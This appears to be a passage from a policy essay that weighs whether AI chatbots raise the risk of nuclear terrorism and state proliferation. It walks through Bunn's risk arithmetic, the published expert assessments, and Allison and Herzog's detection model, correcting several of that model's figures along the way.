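Bunn offered these numbers as one plausible set and invited readers to substitute their own. Informed estimates of the ten-year risk at the time ranged from 1% to 50%. His figure for attempts is high because it allows for attempts that nobody detected. Counting only the three to six known attempts of the previous 15 years would put each group's yearly chance of an attempt at 10% to 20%, and at 15% the ten-year risk falls to about 16%. No terrorist nuclear attack has happened in the 20 years since he wrote. The chance of that was about even under his original numbers, so it is only weak evidence that they were too high.

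In Bunn's example, obtaining material is difficult but realistic, so knowledge matters a great deal. If a model doubled the chance of turning material into a weapon, from 40% to 80%, the ten-year risk would rise from 29% to 51%. If only 1% of attempts obtained material, the same doubling would raise the risk from 1.7% to 3.3%. The relative change is nearly the same in both cases, but the absolute change is about 14 times larger in the first.

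A chatbot is unlikely to double that chance, because designing the weapon is only part of the step, which also includes moving the material and making and assembling the parts. Increasing the chance by a tenth, from 40% to 44%, would raise the ten-year risk from 29% to about 32%. Bunn put the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so even this much help would add about $100 billion to the expected losses over a decade. If only 1% of attempts obtained material, the same help would add about $7 billion, which is much less but not negligible.

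The risk also depends on how often groups try, and Bunn expected them to try more often when they thought they could succeed. A chatbot that made its users overconfident could therefore increase the risk without improving their design. If each group's yearly chance of making an attempt rose from 30% to 40%, the ten-year risk would rise from 29% to 37%. A chatbot that accurately described the difficulties might lower the risk.

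Bunn's numbers support the Forum's advice about where to spend money. In his scenario, better security halves the success rate of thefts, cuts that of black market purchases by 40%, and discourages a fifth of all attempts, and the ten-year risk falls from 29% to 14%. Denying every group the improvement of a tenth would prevent a rise of only about three percentage points. But a government can do both, and restricting a chatbot may cost far less than guarding every store of nuclear material.

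### Whether information helps people obtain material

In the first example, adding one percentage point to the chance of obtaining material has the same effect as adding 30 points to the chance of a successful design. So the third premise, that a model supplies information, not material, needs more scrutiny than it usually gets. If information helps people obtain material even slightly, scarcity is a reason to worry about models.

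Operators protect nuclear material partly by restricting details of layouts, transport and security systems, to make it hard for an attacker to choose a target or plan an attack. The Forum's specialists identified three ways AI could in theory weaken this protection. It could combine scattered public information about a facility, help to plan an attack, or produce convincing false messages that deceive staff or disrupt systems. The Forum describes the list as preliminary and reports no tests or cases.

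The concern about public information arises because the civil nuclear industry has traditionally been open about safety and operations. People once had to request many of the industry's documents and read them one by one, which took so long that few bothered. A model can read them in minutes. The Forum suggests limiting the sensitive information that models can find, either by removing it from the models or by having the industry publish less. Publishing less would make it harder for people who live near a plant, and journalists who write about it, to judge whether it is safe, because they need some of the same information. Apparently no one has published a measurement of how much a model adds to what a patient person could collect anyway.

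There is more evidence about planning, though hardly any of it is nuclear. According to an opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026), a recent study found that the Nigerian extremist group Boko Haram was using AI to plan attacks. Police described a January 2025 bombing in Las Vegas as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device, according to the same piece. These cases show that violent people consult chatbots, but not that the attacks would have failed without them. The attackers also did not have to overcome the kind of security that surrounds nuclear material. Broekaert and Clarke, who studied the Islamic State's use of AI, judge that AI makes the likelier threats, such as planning operations, only moderately more severe, though they add that small gains can build up over time.

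The Amazon trial of novices' smuggling plans is the closest thing to a direct test. It found no gain large enough to meet the researchers' standard, though it could have missed a smaller one. It is better evidence than any of the cases above because it had a comparison group and a nuclear task.

A small gain from AI could matter because nuclear sites use several independent layers of security, a principle called defence in depth. If a thief had to get past four layers and had a 30% chance at each, the chance of passing all four would be 0.8%. If a model raised each chance by a fifth, to 36%, the overall chance would about double, to 1.7%. This assumes the model helps equally with every layer. If it helped with only one, the overall chance would rise by a fifth. Operators can also use AI to look for weaknesses, and they know their sites better than a thief does.

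The main source on deception is *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington. It warns that adversaries could use personal data and AI to send tailored messages to large numbers of people with nuclear duties, to deceive, harass or extort them. It focuses mostly on people who operate nuclear weapons, but workers at civil facilities leave similar data online. The evidence is indirect. The study cites 2015 research in which computers judged people's personalities from their social media activity better than other people did, but judging someone's personality is much easier than persuading them to betray their employer. Its examples of large-scale manipulation come from politics and advertising, not nuclear sites.

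AI's abilities are better documented in hacking. Anthropic's Mythos model found weaknesses in classified government systems during an exercise, and OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its Astra model. Neither finding concerns a nuclear facility. Facilities can keep their most important control systems disconnected from outside networks, and nobody can steal uranium through a computer alone. A hacker might still weaken the security around the material or help someone sabotage a plant. Sabotage doesn't require obtaining fissile material or designing a weapon, so the argument from scarcity does not apply.

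This leaves the third premise in doubt. AI has hacking abilities that could plausibly help someone obtain nuclear material, but there is no public case of it doing so. The doubt also makes prevention harder. The Forum points out that in biology and chemistry, experts can identify some knowledge that is dangerous in itself. By contrast, much of what a thief would want to know about a nuclear site resembles ordinary information about other guarded sites, so a filter for nuclear weapons knowledge would miss it.

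### What the expert assessments rest on

Most published assessments of AI and nuclear weapons rely on specialists' opinions. The main ones are the Forum's assessment, Shaw and colleagues' study, the Federation of American Scientists' report, Stewart's 2024 framework, and Bajema and Zarka's survey in *Revolution or Evolution?* (2025). None of these five assessments describes a test of an AI model's nuclear abilities.

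| Assessment | Basis | View of AI and nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Stewart, February 2024 | One researcher's analysis | Outlining a production process adds little; code for simulations could add more |
| Bajema and Zarka, September 2025 | Interviews, a survey and a workshop | AI makes capable actors more efficient |
| Shaw and colleagues, November 2025 | Interviews with 32 experts | AI might make it easier to produce material |
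| Frontier Model Forum, January 2026 | Workshops | Material is the main obstacle |
| Federation of American Scientists, March 2026 | A roundtable of over 60 people, with two background essays | One of the essays expects AI to have little effect on who gets the bomb |

These sources are connected, so their agreement counts for less. The VCDNP held the Forum's workshops and published Bajema and Zarka's report. Bajema works at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a US center that published Stewart's paper and helped found the VCDNP. Stewart thanks her for suggesting edits.

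Bajema and Zarka's study is the most systematic of the five. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, paid for the year-long project. The researchers interviewed specialists, held a workshop, and sent a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Between 20 and 42 people answered each of the main nuclear questions, most of them from the United States and allied countries. The researchers considered much of the existing literature speculative, so they favoured people who advise governments.

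They sum up the nuclear findings as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". The specialists thought AI could help with simulations, with making some components and, to a limited extent, with running plants that produce nuclear material. They did not think it would significantly reduce the cost or risk of a weapons programme. For all three kinds of weapon, they regarded AI as "an accelerator, not an equaliser", which would mostly help people who already had expertise and resources.

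Bajema and Zarka report what "most" respondents thought but give no percentages, and with 20 people answering a question, "most" could mean 11. The main problem is that respondents were predicting what AI would do, which a larger sample would not have solved. Experienced engineers may know why weapons programmes fail and still misjudge how much a model would help avoid those failures. Bajema and Zarka recommend that governments establish a baseline for a range of models and test them often for uplift, which would provide the evidence their study lacks.

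Many interviewees also said that terrorists and weaker states that need AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't put the answers into practice. This is persuasive about a novice who asks a few questions and then tries to build something, but less so about someone who works with a model every day for a year and may not remain a novice.

Bajema and Zarka also criticise other researchers for studying what AI makes possible while ignoring what people want to do. Terrorists can choose conventional weapons, which are much easier to acquire and control, and few groups have gone from an interest in weapons of mass destruction to real efforts to get them. In Bunn's formula, this means a low rate of attempts, which keeps the risk down even if AI raises every other probability.

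The Federation of American Scientists' roundtable in February 2026 was mainly about AI in the command and control of existing weapons. Its published findings barely cover how new countries or groups might get nuclear weapons. Panda and Austin Long of MIT discuss that subject in essays they wrote for the participants beforehand, which give their personal views. Long argues that AI can speed up weapon design only if it has a great deal of data on how weapons perform. The United States has the most, from its nuclear tests, so he expects "the rich will get richer". He thinks that without such data, AI is unlikely to change which countries acquire weapons or how far their arsenals grow. China might be an exception, because it has the money and computers but fewer test results.

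Long's argument is strong for advanced weapon design, but it leaves out more ordinary kinds of help, such as explaining to an engineer why a machine keeps breaking down, which doesn't require data from nuclear tests. A state might also obtain classified design data by theft. Bajema and Zarka warn that hackers who use AI may be able to steal it as weapons programmes store more of their information digitally. That would give a state far better information than a model trained on public text could.

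In his paper, Stewart described five kinds of help an AI model might give: outlining a production process, giving technical assistance, writing code for simulations, designing parts, and sending designs to a manufacturer. He thought an outline would add little, because the information was probably already in books and on the web. He expected simulation code to be one of the most important kinds of help. He found that the models of early 2024 could not design working parts, but warned that such limits could disappear rapidly. Models have since become much better at writing code, so his account of their weaknesses is no longer reliable.

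His list of the stages in making a nuclear weapon is still useful because most of them concern producing fissile material. Technical information that helped with those stages would help someone obtain the material, and the third premise doesn't account for this.

Several of Shaw and colleagues' interviewees feared that AI, together with advanced manufacturing, could make it easier to enrich uranium, especially in secret. AI might make obscure knowledge and know-how easier to find, or help researchers recognise dead ends sooner. Judge Warren had a similar fear about the *Progressive* article. The interviewees also stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a nuclear weapons organisation. Shaw and colleagues present a range of opinions, not a consensus, and don't say how many of the 32 interviewees were worried about enrichment. They also chose not to study whether AI helps actors with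 few capabilities, so their report is little guide to what a terrorist group could do.

Bajema and Zarka's specialists were more sceptical about enrichment. They thought AI could help improve the process and solve problems with it, but that the complexity of the work and a shortage of data would limit the benefit. This disagreement hardly matters for a terrorist group, which would almost certainly be unable to build a production plant even with a model's help. But a state with engineers and money can obtain material by solving a long series of technical problems, and a model might help with many of them.

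## A model of AI and secret state weapons programmes

A state that makes its own fissile material usually tries to hide the work, because other governments may bomb the plant or cut off its supplies if they find it. AI might help the state's engineers build the plant and keep it hidden, but it might also help inspectors find it. Allison and Herzog (2025) model this contest mathematically in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, published in the journal *Risk Analysis*. They call the model a heuristic for comparing policies, not a forecast.

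### How the model works

Allison and Herzog give proliferators (states that want a bomb) a score P(t) for their ability to evade detection *t* years after 2025. Inspectors and intelligence agencies get a score D(t) for their ability to find secret programmes. The units are arbitrary, and only the gap matters. They call the gap the Relative Advantage Index, or RAI:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P starts at 20 and D at 50, because most specialists think detectors are ahead today. P then follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 120, since even excellent design software can't remove the limits set by physics and the supply of material:

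P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate of P. D rises in steps because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis. For example, inspectors gained wider powers after the discovery in 1991 that they had largely missed Iraq's secret programme. In the baseline, D rises to 55 after three years and to 59 after seven.

The gap determines the chance that someone discovers an attempt:

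chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The 0.10 keeps the chance of detection from falling below 10%, because even a very well hidden programme might be found by luck. The 0.4 sets how steeply the chance falls as proliferators catch up and pull ahead. The chance is almost 100% when they are 30 points behind, 55% when the two sides are level, and 12% when proliferators are 10 points ahead. The paper also prints a simpler version of this formula with the opposite sign, which would make well-hidden programmes easier to find. This must be a mistake, since the published results fit the version above.

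States begin secret attempts at a rate λ of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. Multiplying λ by the chance of escaping detection, and adding this up over ten years, gives R(10), the expected number of undetected attempts:

R(10) = ∫₀¹⁰ λ × (1 − chance of detection) dt

If attempts are independent of each other, the probability of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R(10)).

### The baseline result

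In the baseline, which Allison and Herzog call "Limited AI", *g* is 0.23. P would double about every three years if it had no ceiling. It overtakes D when it reaches 55:

120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t)) = 55, so t = ln(4.23) / 0.23 ≈ 6.3 years

The chance of detection falls so steeply around this point that the model behaves almost like a switch. Hardly any attempt escapes before P overtakes D, and about 90% escape afterwards. R(10) is therefore roughly the rate of attempts, times 0.9, times the 3.7 years for which P is ahead:

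R(10) ≈ 0.05 × 0.9 × 3.7 ≈ 0.17

The probability of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−0.17), or about 0.16. (Working out the full integral gives an R(10) closer to 0.16 than to the published 0.17, which makes no practical difference.)

### Faster AI, better detection and more attempts

Growth is faster in two other scenarios, "Disruptive AI", with a doubling time of 25 months, and "Transformative AI", with one of seven months. Allison and Herzog then add a detection "moonshot", in which governments quickly fund three larger upgrades. D rises by 12 points after one year, by ten after three and by ten more after six, and the 0.4 in the formula becomes 0.6. They also consider a version in which more states are tempted to try, with the rate of attempts rising towards four times its normal level once proliferators lead by around 40 points.

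| Scenario | P overtakes D after | R(10) | With detection moonshot | With more states tempted | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 6.3 years | 0.17 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| Disruptive AI | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

The moonshot removes 98% of the risk in the slowest scenario, half in the middle one and almost none in the fastest, where it delays the crossing from 1.1 years to only about 1.4. In the worst case, an R(10) of 1.44 means a 76% chance of at least one undetected attempt, and the moonshot lowers that to 59%. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can contain the risk from moderate progress in AI. If progress is very fast, they think governments would do more good by restricting the technology, for example through export controls on AI models, or by giving states less reason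 to want a bomb.

The 98% figure depends on counting only the first ten years. Allison and Herzog treat the moonshot as keeping detectors ahead indefinitely, but D stops at 82 while P continues towards 120. P passes 82 after about 10.3 years, just outside the period they count, so detectors would need further upgrades to keep their lead. Over 15 years, R would be about 0.39 without the moonshot and 0.21 with it, a reduction of a little under half.

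Some of the other published figures don't follow from the printed formulas. With more states tempted, the formulas give about 0.19, 0.42 and 1.34 for the three scenarios, not the published 0.17, 0.36 and 1.44, so the code probably used slightly different settings. A more important error is Allison and Herzog's claim that raising the detection floor from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. In their formula, the risk is proportional to one minus the floor, so it would fall by only about 6%. This weakens their case that raising the floor is one of the best ways to spend money.

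### What the results can show

The growth rates determine most of the results, and none of them comes from a nuclear programme. The slowest matches the spread of 3D printing and commercial satellite imagery, although satellite imagery mainly helps people trying to detect secret programmes. The middle rate comes from the doubling of transistors on computer chips and from the 25 months between OpenAI's releases of GPT-4 and o3, although the time between two releases doesn't show how much better the second model is. The fastest comes from the observation that some AI abilities were doubling every seven months.

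Nobody has measured how much any of these technologies helped a state hide a weapons programme, so R(10) is not evidence of uplift. Some AI benchmarks have improved even faster since the paper appeared. That might justify a higher growth rate for AI's general abilities, but it wouldn't show how much those abilities help a secret programme.

Allison and Herzog tested their model by changing its settings one at a time, and found that faster AI always meant more risk. The formulas guarantee this, because a higher *g* makes P overtake D sooner. The size of the risk, however, depends on the starting scores. If D started at 60 instead of 50, P would take about 8.3 years to overtake it, and the baseline R(10) would fall to about 0.08. It is hard to say which starting point is better, because the scores don't measure anything in particular. Allison and Herzog have put an interactive version online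 so that readers who doubt their choices can try others.

The starting gap also implies that detectors would be almost certain to catch a secret programme today, which seems too optimistic. Allison and Herzog themselves cite international inspectors' target of about a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of significant amounts of material. Even 90% may be too high for a secret plant, since inspectors who check declared material know where to look.

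The rate of attempts has only slightly better support. Allison and Herzog assume that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5% chance per year of starting a secret programme. They compare the resulting rate of 0.05 a year with the four secret efforts discovered between 1991 and 2024. Two of those had begun before 1991, and the other two, in Iran and Syria, give a rate of about 0.06 a year. But two events in 34 years are consistent with any rate from about 0.007 to 0.21, which would put the baseline R(10) anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.7. The count also leaves out undiscovered programmes.

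R(10) also counts every attempt to build a bomb, because the model has no term for whether a state succeeds, even though many past programmes failed. The model applies the chance of detection once to each attempt, while a real programme may last for many years. If a programme had a separate 10% chance of being detected each year, it would have only a 48% chance of staying hidden for seven years (0.9⁷), compared with 90% in the model.

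Finding a programme doesn't always stop it. North Korea's restarted programme is one of the four discovered efforts, and it still produced a bomb. Some states may not try to hide their programmes at all. Allison and Herzog describe two other strategies that the political scientist Vipin Narang identified: developing civilian nuclear technology while putting off the decision to build a weapon, and racing for a bomb in the open. AI that saved engineers time could help with either, but the model covers only secret attempts.

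A further difficulty is that P stands for the ability to hide a programme, while much of the argument for expecting P to grow is that AI will make weapons easier to build. A faster or smaller project does give detectors less to find, but making a project easier does not always make it easier to hide. For example, 3D printing might make it easier for a state to produce the machines for an enrichment plant, but the plant would still give off as much heat as one with ordinary machines, according to Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*.

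### Whether states can absorb the technology

In a 2025 essay that predates Allison and Herzog's paper, Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, expects AI, 3D printing and satellite imaging to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. A new technology helps a weapons programme only if the state acquires it, learns to use it and fits it into the rest of the programme, and if other governments fail to counter it. States often fail to learn to use the technology or to fit it in because they lack skilled workers, suppliers, competent managers or a strong enough reason to finish. He notes that states transferred sensitive nuclear technology at least 14 times between 1958 and 2002, with limited success.

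Montgomery's main example is A. Q. Khan's network. Khan stole incomplete and inaccurate plans for an enrichment machine from Urenco, a European company that had already abandoned the design. By one estimate Montgomery cites, Pakistan took six years to complete its version, while countries that developed simpler machines of their own took two years on average. Khan later said that his Iranian and Libyan customers lacked the infrastructure, staff and know-how to use what he sold them. They also relied on the same parts, which gave intelligence agencies a pattern to look for. By 2000, American and British agencies knew that Khan was supplying Libya. Montgomery concludes that the network slowed the spread of nuclear weapons overall.

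That conclusion is hard to prove, because nobody knows how Iran and Libya would have done without Khan. North Korea's case also complicates it. North Korea chose a better design than Khan's other customers and soon made the parts itself, which probably enlarged its arsenal, although its first test used plutonium rather than enriched uranium. Montgomery's account of why states fail can explain this, since North Korea was better able to absorb the technology. But that explanation also means a technology most states can't use might still greatly help one that can.

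Allison and Herzog reply that AI, unlike the equipment in Montgomery's historical cases, is cheap, general-purpose and already in wide commercial use, so a government would find people who know how to use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the military's drone operations. They also expect language models to pass on some tacit knowledge.

The reply is convincing about AI itself, but less so about the rest of a weapons programme. Ukraine's hobbyists could already fly drones, which was the skill the army needed. An engineer who is good at using a chatbot still needs workshops, suppliers and a boss who will accept an honest completion date, which Iraq's scientists didn't have.

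Montgomery says little about language models. He treats AI mostly as a tool for detection, and his only example of AI helping to build something is faster prototyping of parts. A model that explained Khan's equipment to his customers might have removed one of the obstacles Montgomery describes. Researchers could test this without using secret information, by running an uplift trial in which engineers have to get unfamiliar civilian machinery working.

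Jeffrey Kaplow, a former CIA analyst of nuclear programmes, gives knowledge more weight than many specialists do. In February 2026 he gave a talk based on *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Nuclear Weapons*, his 2025 book chapter with Ryan Musto. According to a student newspaper's report of the talk, The Flat Hat's *AI Club hosts Professor Kaplow for talk on future of nuclear weapons*, a lack of nuclear engineering knowledge and research is one of the biggest obstacles to building a bomb today, and AI could in theory fill the gap. This is compatible with the view that material is the bottleneck, since producing material takes engineers. But "in theory" is an important qualification. A 2024 commentary from the European Leadership Network omits it and claims that people who don't know how to produce fissile material can acquire weapons of mass destruction with AI's help, though no published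 test supports a claim that strong.

The two sides also disagree about what holds states back. Allison and Herzog think the difficulty of building a bomb has deterred some states, which might reconsider if AI made it easier. Montgomery points to Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and others that explored nuclear weapons but apparently lacked a clear enough reason to continue. AI would change little for a state that doesn't want a bomb, but it could change more if that state's security worsened, because AI might shorten the time between deciding to build a weapon and having one.

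Herzog has since put more emphasis on AI companies. Shaw, Herzog and Potter argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that decisions about whether and how to release advanced models can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. Restricting releases would make most sense if something like the fastest scenario is right, but the argument for restriction is not evidence for that scenario.

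### AI as an aid to detection

Detectors can use AI too. Allison and Herzog describe several examples:

- Analysts use AI to search satellite images, and researchers are trying it on thermal images that can show heat from reactors or enrichment plants.
- Intelligence agencies use pattern-recognition software to look for suspicious purchases in trade, financial and shipping records.
- The organisation that monitors nuclear testing uses machine learning to help distinguish explosions from earthquakes.
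- The International Atomic Energy Agency is applying AI to remote monitoring and inspections.

Commercial satellite images and better data analysis had already helped people outside government before the latest AI models. In remarks published by New Paradigms Forum as *Emerging Technologies and the Nuclear Weapons Arena*, a former State Department verification official says such images and analysis have done "impressive things" for intelligence work that uses only public sources.

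Trials of AI have had mixed results. Montgomery cites a 2021 report from Savannah River National Laboratory on a machine-learning program that searched news articles for signs of nuclear proliferation and missed known risks. The program is old by AI standards, and current models might do much better. But secret plants are extremely rare, so even a better model could produce mostly false alarms, as Anthropic's classifier may. Analysts would have to check the alarms by other means, and a government could hardly accuse another of building a bomb because of a warning that nobody could explain.

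States that want to hide their weapons programmes can also adapt. Montgomery warns that they can use published satellite images to learn which kinds of facilities are easy to find, and can use AI to spread false information as cover. Allison and Herzog add that deliberate concealment makes it hard for thermal imaging systems to find nuclear sites without human help.

In Allison and Herzog's model, AI can do little to help detectors. P grows about five times as fast in the fastest scenario as in the slowest, but D gets the same upgrades in both. Allison and Herzog justify this on the grounds that inspection agencies are slow to adopt new tools, because they have small budgets, must validate their methods and need the consent of governments that guard their sovereignty. This is a good reason to expect detectors to lag, but it doesn't justify assuming that they gain nothing extra from AI that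 doubles in ability every seven months. Intelligence agencies don't need the consent of the states they watch, and they can use commercial AI as easily as a proliferator can. The fastest scenario therefore shows what might happen if AI progress mostly helped proliferators.

Herzog has also proposed a six-month pilot in which the United States and China would test whether AI can better protect civilian nuclear material and facilities from theft, sabotage and terrorism, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New Tools & Emerging Technologies*. The pilot could provide some measurements of AI's value to defenders, which the model lacks, but it wouldn't show whether AI can find a secret enrichment plant.
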